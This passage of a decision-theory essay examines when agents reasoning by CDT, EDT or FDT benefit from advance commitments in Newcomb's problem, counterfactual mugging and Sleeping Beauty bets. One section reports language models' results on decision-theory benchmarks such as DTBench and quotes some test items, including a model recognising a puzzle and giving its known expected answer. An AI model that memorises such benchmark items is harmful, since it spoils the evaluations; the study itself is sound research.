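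If she could choose a whole plan at the start, she would not settle on this plan. While she is confident that he forecast one box, taking both boxes and betting against him looks better, at $175. But as she leans towards doing that, she becomes confident that he forecast both boxes, and then taking one box and betting against him looks better. According to Schwarz, the only stable state is indecision, which is worth $75, so being able to choose a whole plan costs her $50. Binding herself before the forecast would have avoided this difficulty, because committing to one box and a bet on the predictor would have caused the forecast she wanted.

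### Transparent boxes

The transparent version, in which the agent sees into both boxes before choosing, has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. An updateful EDT agent who sees the large box full takes both, just as she would refuse to pay the driver once in town. She too needs a commitment here, and without one she averages only $11,000.

An EDT agent has longer to commit than a CDT agent does. Suppose the predictor has set up the boxes, but she hasn't looked inside them yet. She can deposit $1,001 with a friend, who will return it unless she takes both boxes when the large one is full. If she then sees $1,000,000, taking both boxes would leave her with $999,999 after losing the deposit, so she takes only the large box. Making the deposit is evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the large box, so before looking she expects far more money with the deposit than without it.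 A CDT agent at the same point would see no benefit in the deposit, because it can't change what is in the boxes.

The EDT agent also has to predict her own behaviour correctly. If she thinks she will leave the $1,000 anyway, the deposit seems to add nothing, and she won't pay even a small fee for it. She sees its value only if she realises that without it she will take both boxes.

Alice could also bind herself by not looking into the boxes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces a test question in which she is about to enter a room with transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask. If she is an updateful EDT agent, the mask turns the problem back into the opaque version, in which she takes one box without any commitment. The mask is then worth up to $979,000 to her, provided the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it. If she follows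 CDT, the mask is worth nothing to her, because she would take both boxes even blindfolded.

The latest useful moment to commit therefore depends on both the boxes and the agent's way of reasoning:

| Agent | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updateful CDT | Before the scan | Before the scan |
| Updateful EDT | No commitment needed | Before she sees the contents |
| Updateless FDT | No commitment needed | No commitment needed |

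### Whether anyone predicts an agent before it can commit

The exception for old scans matters only if somebody makes forecasts from them. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, thinks this is almost never a problem for humans, and probably isn't one for almost any agent, because nobody has been predicting their uncommitted selves accurately enough. He adds that the forecast would have to distinguish someone who was going to make a blanket commitment from someone who adopted FDT, and the two are very similar.

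This is plausible for people. An old friend might guess someone's choice with 60% accuracy, which would be enough given the sums of money in Newcomb's problem. But his guess is probably based on traits that the chooser knows she has. Once she takes those into account, her choice may give her no further evidence about what he guessed. A forecast made before she had heard of the problem could track her reasoning on the day only if it used a model of her mind that nobody has.

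It is less plausible for software. Anyone with a copy of a program can give it the exact question it will later face and record the answer. If the program's behaviour is partly random, they can run it a thousand times. They can also keep the old version after the program has rewritten itself. Which version the predictor scanned then matters more than the date of the scan, because today's rewrite cannot affect a forecast made tomorrow from last year's code.

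Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to show how this could harm an agent. A researcher has the program's original code and will threaten it only if he is confident that it will pay. The program knows this and can still rewrite itself before he decides. Rewriting itself to refuse would be wise, since a researcher who could foresee the rewrite from the original code would not threaten it. But CDT treats the researcher's forecast as independent of the rewrite, so the program does not rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein add that it would not have done so even before the researcher got the code, if his forecast was going to be based on the original version.

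Developers already make forecasts of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and tests its behaviour before release. If a model made a commitment after release, its developer would therefore have already examined earlier versions of it. This counts against extending Schmied's claim to almost all agents, though it doesn't show that any model has faced a problem with Newcomb's payoffs.

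A designer can avoid much of the trouble by including the commitment before releasing the program. Outsiders can then scan only versions that have it, although the developer may still have older versions that don't. This works less well for commitments the program makes later, when it foresees a new kind of situation, and a hybrid mainly relies on these.

A causal reasoner can also take one box without having committed if the predictor makes his forecast by running a copy of its program, because the reasoner may not be able to tell whether it is the copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box, and if it is the original, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better if the reasoner thinks it has more than about a 0.1% chance of being the copy, and with one simulation and one real run that chance might reasonably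 be a half. The same reasoning applies to transparent boxes, since a copy can be shown a full box that does not exist. However, the argument requires the reasoner to care about money that another run of its program will receive, and it fails if the predictor reads the code without running it.

### Agents said to need no foresight

Defenders of FDT say their agent needs no such preparation. She can take one box even if she had never thought about predictors before meeting one. Sceptics ask when she began to follow FDT. If she already followed it when the predictor scanned her, adopting it was itself an advance commitment, and a CDT agent could have made a commitment with the same effect. If she adopted it only when she saw the boxes, the predictor scanned someone who used a different decision procedure. Defenders of FDT must then show that his forecast is linked to what she decides now.

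This link is harder to establish between two separate agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. If their choices match with probability m, an agent expects 2m from cooperating and 3 − 2m from defecting, so cooperating is better only if m exceeds 0.75. At m = 0.9, an agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Two agents who both consult FDT might match much less than 90% of the time, because they might describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

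Copies of one program that receive the same input come much closer to meeting the condition. For different language models, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures similarity by how often two models give the same answer to decision-theory questions. Two random policies would agree about 34.1% of the time. A similarity score is some evidence of a link, but two models can give the same answers for unrelated reasons and then choose differently when money is at stake.

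The sceptics' argument is weaker against the claim that FDT agents need less foresight than against the claim that they will outcompete everyone else. An agent that adopted FDT years ago had to do so before the prediction, but it didn't have to imagine this predictor or these boxes. A hybrid with a rule only for predictors it had imagined would be unprepared for others. To match the FDT agent, the hybrid would need a much broader commitment, which at some point would no longer be targeted.

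### Whether language models recognise these problems

Before a hybrid can commit, it must recognise that it may face a predictor. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions for testing language models on Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents or predictors do. The capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have correct answers. The attitude questions ask which choice the model itself favours. Models that scored higher on the capability questions also tended to agree more with EDT.

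Epoch AI describes the current version, DTBench, as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test capability and 130 test attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100%. The question about Alice's sleep mask tests capability. One attitude question is about a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, in which one copy chooses first but the other doesn't see its choice.

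Recent models answer nearly all of the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic ran the dataset on its own recent models and again found that better understanding went with more agreement with EDT. Both also increased when a model did more reasoning before answering. Anthropic mentions an argument for expecting training to push models towards CDT instead, since many reinforcement learning methods favour actions that cause high reward, which is what CDT recommends.

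*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), an informal test, put Newcomb's problem to seven models current in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box, as had every model in a similar test in June 2025. Among philosophers in a 2020 survey, taking both boxes was the most common answer, chosen by about 39%. When the $1,000,000 was cut to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes.

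A model that switches to two-boxing could still be reasoning from principle, although the post suggests otherwise. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing now has an expected payoff of $990.99 and two-boxing $1,010.01, so EDT and FDT also recommend taking both boxes. They recommend one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated nearly the same expected values as DeepSeek but still took one box. The test is small, and its author warns that the wording of the question may have influenced the answers.

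Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often considered FDT by name. In 102 transcripts, it worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT against CDT, and it always chose the answer FDT and EDT favoured. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. Anthropic had no expert labels to check these conclusions, but suggests that the model's attitudes may be closer to FDT than to EDT.

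This does little to show whether the model is updateless. With transparent boxes, FDT without updating disagrees with updateful versions of both CDT and EDT, and the model classified none of the 102 transcripts as having that pattern. A comment in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* confirms that the dataset has only a few questions that separate updateful EDT from updateless theories. After setting aside some questions whose wording confuses the comparison, Emery Cooper looked at 17 on which another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, departed from EDT's answer. She judged that updateful EDT and the updateless theories gave different answers on only two of them.

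The questions also state each problem in full, including the predictor. A hybrid would have to notice a predictor on its own, during other work and early enough to commit. In a transcript Anthropic published, Mythos 5 instead recognised the question as a puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, recalled which answer they defend, and gave that as the expected answer.

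## Counterfactual mugging: committing before the coin is known

In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays gets nothing for it, because she would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way. By contrast, a hitchhiker who pays the driver has been rescued, and an agent who leaves $1,000 in the transparent box usually goes home with $1,000,000.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) describes a version in which a stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives her nothing in return. If it lands tails, he runs a copy of her program as though the coin had landed heads to find out whether she would have paid, and gives her $1,000 if so.

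An agent who commits beforehand to paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. An updateful agent who makes no commitment will refuse to pay once she has seen heads, whether she reasons causally or evidentially, because she knows that paying won't earn her anything. She therefore gets nothing on tails either, so the commitment is worth up to $450 to her. An updateless agent pays on heads even without a commitment.

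Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with a prize of $10,000 and an expected gain of $4,950. He notes that an agent who knew of the deal in advance could contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. But in his version she will never meet the stranger again and first hears of the game after the toss, so she cannot make the advance commitment that a hybrid would use.

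Soto adds that the stranger need only predict better than chance, but at these stakes he must be right more than 55% of the time. If he is right with probability p, the expected gain from committing is 1,000p − 550. With Nesov's larger prize, the threshold is 50.5%.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that in counterfactual mugging, the agent who has to choose exists whatever she does. When the coin lands heads, she faces the same request even if she is someone who would always have refused. The hitchhiker who has reached town, by contrast, can reason that an accurate driver would have left her in the desert if she were someone who wouldn't pay.

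This also makes resolve harder to rely on. Under Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance, the hitchhiker pays because she is still better off than if she had never given her word. After heads, keeping her word leaves the agent $100 worse off than if she had never given it, so she may break it. The stranger can foresee this, so the agent's assurance earns her nothing on tails. To get the money on tails, she needs a stricter kind of resolve or a deposit.

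### Foreseeing only some of the games

Suppose a hybrid agent plays many of these games, each with its own coin, and foresees a fraction *a* of them in time to commit. It gains an average of $450 in the games it foresees and nothing in the others, so it averages $450*a* per game. Policy selection averages $450 per game. The hybrid averages $405 if it foresees 90% of the games and $225 if it foresees half.

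The share depends on both what she imagines and how she words her commitments. A promise to pay "if the coin lands heads" doesn't cover a stranger who rolls a die. She could instead promise to pay in any game that had a positive expected value before the chance event, which would also cover dice, cards and horse races.

Whether she should commit depends on whom she expects to meet. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused to pay the original stranger. If No-mega also pays $1,000, and the agent assigns probability q to meeting him instead of the stranger, committing is worth $450(1 − q) and not committing is worth $1,000q, so committing is better only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent has to make the same estimate, so the possibility of meeting No-mega doesn't favor either design.

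### Committing when she half knows the result

The agent can still gain by committing after the toss, provided she isn't too sure how the coin fell. If she thinks it fell heads with probability h, committing gains her

1,000(1 − h) − 100h = 1,000 − 1,100h,

which is positive as long as h is below 10/11, or about 91%. This assumes that the stranger copies her program after she commits. If he copied it last week, a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing now, just as she saw none in Newcomb's problem after an old scan.

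Suppose she picks up clues one at a time, each twice as likely if the coin fell heads as if it fell tails:

| Clues pointing to heads | Her probability of heads | Gain from committing now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | $450 |
| 1 | 67% | $267 |
| 2 | 80% | $120 |
| 3 | 89% | $22 |
| 4 | 94% | −$35 |

After the fourth clue, she no longer wants to commit. An updateless agent values the policy of paying at $450 throughout.

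The effect of waiting to commit depends on which copy of her the stranger runs. Suppose a witness who is right 98% of the time tells her the result before she decides, and she commits only if he says "tails". If the stranger runs a copy he made after she decided, she averages 0.5 × 0.98 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = $489. This is more than the $450 she would average by committing without the witness's report, because she rarely commits when she would have to pay.

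If he instead replays the whole episode as it would have gone on heads, including the witness, the copy hears "heads" 98% of the time and refuses. She then averages at most 0.5 × 0.02 × (1,000 − 100) = $9. This replay is closer to Soto's version, in which the stranger wants to know what she would have done if the coin had landed heads. Against such a stranger, she should commit before she hears the witness.

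### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Soto also considers a game in which the stranger uses the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the stranger asks for $100. If it is odd, he rewards those who would have paid had it been even. To show that he didn't choose a digit he knew to be even, he could ask the agent for a random number before telling her about the game, and use the digit in that position. If she has no idea what the digit is, she considers even and odd equally likely, so committing again has an expected value of $450.

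There is always a time before a coin toss when nobody knows the result, but there is no such time for the digit of pi. The agent is uncertain about the digit only until she calculates it, and she may do that long before she has any reason to commit. A program might have computed pi years earlier to test its hardware. If it found an even digit, h is now 1, and committing would cost it $100.

An agent may know the answer without having set out to compute it. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* gives the example of a powerful universal inductor, a predictor that favours sequences with short descriptions. A sequence that follows a simple rule forever has a much shorter description than one that follows the rule for a long time and then departs from it, so the predictor already has good beliefs about the later digits. An updateless agent that used these beliefs as its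 prior would also refuse to pay. To pay, it would need a prior that left out the results of its own computations, which the post calls logical updatelessness.

The hybrid therefore gains less from foreseeing a game if it already knows the digit. Suppose it foresees 80% of the digit games but already knows the digit in a quarter of those. If the stranger gives no credit for commitments made with that knowledge, the hybrid earns 0.6 × 450 = $270 per game.

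### The price of learning

Soto sees a general trade-off here. Learning the digit might help the agent with mathematics, or with some task she can't yet imagine. But if she lets her choices depend on it, she will no longer pay in the even case to benefit herself in the odd case.

Suppose knowing the digit is worth $5 to her for other purposes. If she commits to paying before she calculates the digit, she gets both the $5 and the $450. If she can't commit yet, but could when the stranger turns up as long as she still doesn't know the digit, staying ignorant is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting him is above 5/450, or about 1.1%. But to calculate this, she must already have thought of the game, and then she could usually commit straight away.

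Soto makes a similar point in a footnote. If an agent knew which mugging she would face, she could commit to paying in that case and still learn whatever she liked. If she knew she would need the digit only for a question on a television quiz, she could commit to calculating it during the quiz and forgetting it afterwards. But he thinks agents usually don't know what situations they will face, or even what they might learn. The trade-off is therefore most serious in the same situations where a hybrid fails to make a commitment.

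Yudkowsky objected in a comment on the post that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant. It can learn anything, because it will respond to the information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and explained that the trade-off is about whether the agent should let its actions depend on the information. Different priors give different answers, and he knows of no rule that settles the question for all of them.

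Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on doesn't help the agent. If she uses the fact that the digit is even to make that decision, she will decide to act on it and refuse to pay. If she ignores that fact when deciding, she is choosing updatelessly.

### Patching the losses with commitments

Another commenter on Soto's post proposed, as a compromise, an agent that updates on its computations but not on its observations. It would pay if a coin fell heads, but not if it had calculated that the digit was even. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter admitted that the agent would do badly in a world full of digit games, but couldn't see why they would be common. If they did come up, the agent could commit itself, for example by building another agent to play for it.

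Soto doubted that computations can be sharply separated from observations, though he was willing to assume it for the sake of argument. He was more worried that other agents might not follow the same rule if they thought they could gain by exploiting those that did. He also pointed out that the patch requires the agent to choose its commitment before it has thought much about anything, so it might choose badly. The commenter replied that the patch was meant as a partial solution. It would help in some situations, as an outside commitment device helps an EDT agent in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems, and the commenter was prepared to lose some value in the rest.

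The hybrid goes further than this compromise because it also updates on observations, so it needs commitments for both coins and digits. Soto's objection to the patch is not very strong against the digit game itself, because the agent can work out from the stakes alone, without thinking about pi, that the commitment is worth $450. The objection is stronger when a commitment's value depends on how other agents will respond to it, since predicting their response may take a lot of thought. Soto has these cases in mind when he claims that situations equivalent to counterfactual mugging are normal when agents deal with each other strategically.

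### How common the games would have to be

A hybrid that foresees a fraction *a* of the games earns $450(1 − *a*) less per game than policy selection. But finding a good policy takes work, and a poor prior leads to mistakes. Suppose that together these are equivalent to losing $1 per decision on average. If the hybrid foresees 80% of the games, policy selection does better only if more than one decision in 90 is a counterfactual mugging. If the hybrid foresees half of them, the threshold is one in 225.

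*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a less far-fetched game that is equivalent to Soto's example of the stranger. Alice receives a card that is either High or Low, and she may show it. An opponent who knows how she thinks then estimates the probability p that the card is High, and she loses 100p² dollars.

If she has a Low card, showing it reduces her loss to nothing, so an updateful Alice shows it. But then her opponent can infer that any card she hides is High, so she loses $100 whenever she has a High card. Her average loss is $50. If she never shows her card, he can only guess that the probability of High is one half, and she loses $25 each time. Never showing her card costs her $25 when it is Low and saves her $75 when it is High.

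People do something similar when they refuse on principle to answer a personal question, even if the true answer would reflect well on them. Games like this may therefore be fairly common. But Alice also knows the rules before she looks at her card, and has time to commit.

The number of games also matters less than the number of unfamiliar kinds of game, because an agent who is caught unprepared by the first game of a kind can commit for the rest. If she meets 50 of Soto's games and misses only the first, she loses $450 in total, or $9 per game. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* reports Yudkowsky's observation that most people say they would pay if they regularly received such offers. A hybrid in that situation would have committed to paying, and might also want to protect its reputation.

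The loss becomes serious only if new kinds of high-stakes games keep appearing and the agent recognises each one too late. Everyday life doesn't seem to be like this, but bargaining between very capable agents might be if each keeps finding new ways to exploit what the others have learned. Nobody has shown how often that would happen.

### Whether a loss from the prior counts

The $450 is an average over both ways the coin could fall. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) questions why an agent who already knows the result should care about that average. If she could have committed before the toss, she should have. But if she was "born into" the problem, with the coin already showing heads, DiGiovanni thinks she shouldn't pay, because the world in which it landed tails doesn't exist and she was never in a position where the two outcomes were equally likely.

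He developed this argument in response to a pair of bets he takes from Briggs. In a version with convenient numbers, experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Then they put her to sleep. They wake her once if the coin fell heads and twice if it fell tails, and each time they offer her a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She can't tell one waking from another.

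If Beauty takes every bet, she loses $2 however the coin lands. Yet each bet looks good when she is offered it. The Sunday bet has an expected gain of $1.50. When she wakes, she considers tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many wakings. As an EDT agent, she expects to choose the same way at every waking, so her expected gain is (1/3) × (−19) + (2/3) × 12, or about $1.67.

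DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit on Sunday, then under EDT she should accept the first bet and refuse the later ones. If she can't commit, she should take the bet when she wakes, because it is the better option given what she then believes. He argues that she can endorse her way of updating even if she would commit to acting as though she hadn't updated, because an agent following EDT compares only the available acts, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable.

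He admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that choices should be best according to a prior. But he thinks the argument from sure losses was supposed to prove more than that principle. He compares his view to Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, on which, for purposes of rationality, a person's earlier and later selves are much like different people. Two people can each act rationally and still be certain to lose money between them.

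One critic insisted that the correct odds are the ones that systematically win. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that "winning" gives very little guidance by itself. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays does better on average over both results of the coin toss, but refusing does better given the result she has seen. She must decide which comparison matters before she can say which choice wins.

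DiGiovanni's argument works best for an agent who learns of the game only after the toss. It works less well for Beauty, who was there on Sunday and would have paid to stop herself from taking the later bets. It also doesn't help someone designing an agent before knowing how any of the coins will fall.

In a symmetric version of the game, the stranger asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $1,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays ends up with $900 for certain, and one who always refuses ends up with nothing. This version tests the refuser's reply more severely, because he can't dismiss the missed $900 as belonging to a world that doesn't exist.

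Without a commitment, a CDT agent still refuses to pay, because paying now has no causal effect on whether she would have paid on the other result. DiGiovanni's EDT agent pays if paying on heads raises her probability that she would have paid on tails by more than ten percentage points, which seems likely because the two requests are so similar. The symmetric game therefore counts against updating only when the agent reasons causally or sees little connection between her two choices.

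### Becoming updateless from now on

Wei Dai raised a practical problem in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. An agent may expect its later self to act against its present preferences but also to be better at working out what to do, so it doesn't want to fix particular acts in advance. Dai thinks the agent should modify itself to become updateless, which amounts to a blanket commitment.

DiGiovanni agrees, but says the agent's prior should be the beliefs it has when it makes the change, including whatever it has already learned. An agent that has seen the coin land heads would then keep its $100 in that game, but would pay in later games of the same kind.

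Dai found it odd that, if most agents eventually make this change, almost nobody will keep updating in the way DiGiovanni thinks is correct. This didn't trouble DiGiovanni. Those agents stop updating because their earlier selves bound them to, and no earlier self bound him. He would stop updating only where he expected doing so to help him in future.

Dai then imagined someone who resolves to study updatelessness and, if it turns out to be right, to adopt it using the beliefs he has today. When he comes to adopt it, he might reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. He could correct for happening not to know about it by acting on the beliefs he had at fifteen. Dai sees nothing to stop him, because people are guided by philosophical arguments and don't run a fixed decision theory that would tell them how far back to go.

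DiGiovanni answered that he has no mistake to correct. His fifteen-year-old self might have wanted him to act differently if he had known about updatelessness, but DiGiovanni doesn't share that standpoint. Another commenter doubted that any past self should have so much power, and asked Dai whether he would have wanted his ten-year-old self to have it.

DiGiovanni's answer has a practical advantage for the hybrid because it ties each commitment to beliefs the agent actually held and a decision it made, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct what a less informed self would have wanted. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), he argues that adding commitments to one's beliefs, values and decision theory isn't ad hoc, because all three together recommend the commitments. This justifies commitments about coins the agent hasn't yet seen, but it gives an agent who has already seen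 heads no reason to pay.

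## A bet on a calculator's answer: when updating itself goes wrong

So far, updating has hurt the hybrid mainly when a driver, a predictor or a stranger with a coin responded to its policy. In an example from Paul Christiano, nobody responds to the agent's policy. The agent thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, for instance that 139,926 differs from some perfect square by a multiple of 314,159. She enters it into a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and the display shows "true". Somebody then offers her a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

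She should refuse. The statement now has a probability of 99%, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01, and she should risk no more than $99 to win $1. Yet an updateful EDT agent may accept this bet, and may risk up to $9,801 to win $1.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the universe is large enough to contain N copies of the agent, where N is huge. Each copy has her own calculator and gets the same offer if it displays "true". The agent cares about the copies' total earnings, as she might if the money went to charity.

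She begins by updating. Her calculator had a 99% chance of displaying "true" if the statement is true and a 1% chance if it is false, so her odds go from 1:1 to 99:1.

Next she asks what to expect if she accepts. Every copy who sees "true" reasons exactly as she does, so if she accepts, they all accept. If the statement is true, there are 0.99N of them, and together they win $0.99N. If it is false, there are only 0.01N of them, and they lose 0.01N × 1,000 = $10N. Her expected total is

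0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N = 0.88N,

so she accepts. The copies who bet are 99 times as numerous if the statement is true, and she already considers it 99 times as likely to be true. Multiplying the two gives 9,801 to 1, or a betting probability of about 99.99%.

Both calculations use the fact that calculators display "true" 99 times as often when the statement is true. Copies that use it twice lose money on average. Before anyone reads a display, the expected total from accepting is 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −4.505N dollars. On average half the copies bet, so this is a loss of $9.01 per bet.

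### What the mistake depends on

The universe doesn't have to be enormous. If the agent has m copies besides herself, she will bet at odds of up to 99 × (1 + 0.99m) / (1 + 0.01m) to 1.

| Other copies | Longest odds she accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 195 to 1 |
| 10 | 981 to 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 8,919 to 1 |
| Very many | 9,801 to 1 |

Eleven other copies are enough to make the $1,000 bet look good. To reason this way, a person would have to believe she had distant duplicates, but a program might be running on a dozen machines.

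She must also care about the copies' winnings. If she cares only about her own, she expects −$9.01 and refuses.

The calculators must err independently. If a single design fault made them all wrong, the same number of copies would see "true" whether the statement was true or false, and she would bet at 99 to 1.

The fact must also be the same for everyone. Mathematical statements meet this condition, as do claims about physical constants or whether a drug works, but rain generally doesn't. If each copy of the walker with the umbrella has different weather, she can't learn anything about her own weather from the number of copies who hear a dry forecast, so she decides correctly.

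Finally, her choice depends on which copies she thinks decide as she does. Suppose those who see "false" get the mirror-image bet, and she takes her choice as evidence about theirs too. Then if all accept, 99% of the copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, whichever answer is right. She expects a total of −$9.01N from accepting, so she refuses. She doesn't have this reason to refuse if only the copies who see "true" get an offer.

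### Why Christiano thinks an EDT agent must be updateless

Christiano considers it essential to EDT to add up the results for everyone who decides alike, at least for an agent who cares about all of them, so he gives up updating instead. If the agent keeps her prior probability of 50% and weights each outcome by the number of copies, the bet has an expected value of −4.505N and she refuses it. She will bet at odds of up to 99 to 1, as an ordinary person would after updating.

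On his view, updating describes what happens inside a correct calculation of expected utility, so an EDT agent shouldn't also update beforehand. He thinks the usual arguments for updating are about how to bet, so if a belief is just the odds at which someone would bet, beliefs result from applying EDT and can't also be inputs to it.

The proof that updating is usually harmless doesn't apply here because it requires that an agent's payoff after one observation not depend on what she would do after another. An agent who sees "false" still has copies who see "true" and bet. She expects those bets to yield 0.01 × 0.99N − 0.99 × 10N = −9.89N, while an agent who sees "true" expects 0.88N from the same bets. The average is −4.505N.

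This argument is strongest for agents with impartial values. Christiano illustrates how selfish agents differ with two copies, A and B, who each have a button. If A presses hers, she loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. If neither knows which copy she is, both press. Once A sees a letter "A" and learns who she is, whether she presses depends on whether she cares about B. Christiano thinks whether to update in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem may also depend on the agent's values, so the calculator example doesn't settle whether a selfish agent should update there.

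### Why causal reasoners escape

A CDT agent counts only the effects of her own bet, which are worth −$9.01 after updating. The number of copies has already affected her probabilities, and she doesn't count it again. An updateful agent who reasons functionally does count it again, because she treats all the copies' choices as the output of one procedure.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, gives a more general account using Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of wakings in it and so gives heads one third, while a halfer skips this step and gives heads one half. Briggs argues that causal reasoners should be thirders and evidential reasoners halfers. A causal thirder counts the wakings in her probabilities and an evidential halfer counts them in her payoffs, so they bet the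 same way, whereas an evidential thirder counts them in both.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) gives an example in which updating can lead to a worse choice. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each waking, she chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Before the toss, the expected payoff is 2.5 for always choosing Left and 2 for always choosing Right. On waking, a thirder assigns heads a probability of 1/3. A causal thirder calculates 5/3 for Left and 4/3 for Right, so she correctly chooses Left. An evidential thirder doubles the payoff of Right because she would choose it at both wakings, so she calculates 5/3 for Left and 8/3 for Right and chooses Right.

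Conitzer proves that a causal thirder maximises her expected payout, as calculated from the prior, if the payoffs of separate choices add up and no choice affects later wakings or what she knows at them. When payoffs interact, she can do badly. In another of his games, Beauty wakes three times and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it every time. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right gets her $100 more whether both are Left or both are Right, so she presses it every time and gets $100. An EDT agent presses Left every time and gets $200.

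*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a result that partly defends the causal thirder. If other agents' choices depend on hers only because they are exact copies of her, she can always accept the policy that is best from the prior. But she may instead settle on a worse one, such as pressing Right three times. A causal hybrid who foresees this game can avoid that by committing beforehand. She therefore needs commitments for some games with copies, but not for the calculator bet.

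### A sure loss for halfers too

Becoming a halfer isn't enough to protect an EDT agent. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a set of bets on which such an agent is certain to lose. Beauty wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday she is offered a bet that Tuesday's room will be grey, and whenever she wakes in a white or black room she is offered a bet that the two rooms are opposite colours.

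| | Coin shows grey | Coin shows opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −$24 | +$9 twice |
| Total if she takes them all | −$2 | −$2 |

The agent takes Sunday's bet because it is worth $1 on average. When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that "opposite" has probability 2/3. A CDT agent then values the next bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −$2 and declines it. An EDT agent assumes that she would choose the same way in a black room, so she values it at (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = $4 and accepts.

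Her calculation includes the black rooms in which the bet wins but omits the one in which it loses. That room occurs only if Monday's room was black and Tuesday's is grey, and she ruled that out when she saw white. Excluding possibilities that contradict what she sees is therefore enough to cause the loss, and any updateful agent must do at least that.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer replies that she might know that room colour has no influence on how her brain makes decisions. Two people who share a bank account and reason alike can make the same mistake, so the loss doesn't depend on amnesia.

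Updating on a proof can cause the same problem as updating on an observation. Suppose two independent mathematical claims each have a 50% probability of being true. Half of an agent's copies try to prove one claim, half try to prove the other, and every copy whose claim is true succeeds. An agent who proves her claim should bet at even odds that both are true. But twice as many copies have a proof if both claims are true than if only one is, so if she thinks they all decide alike, she will bet at 2 to 1.

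### DiGiovanni's defence

DiGiovanni accepts in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that his view can recommend bets at odds that don't match his beliefs. He doesn't see this as a mistake, because he thinks a decision should take account of both how likely a world is and, separately, how many agents in it will choose as he does. He would commit in advance to avoid a sure loss when there is time, as with Beauty's Sunday bets.

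He also objects to choosing a way of updating because it works well with EDT. Someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is right would have to update to the extent that she doubted EDT, and an altruist would have to form different beliefs from an egoist with the same evidence. He can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should depend on values.

One critic compared DiGiovanni to someone who knows two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after, and who therefore adds red twice. DiGiovanni answered that he isn't trying to do what looked best from the prior, and that EDT and a rule for updating serve different purposes.

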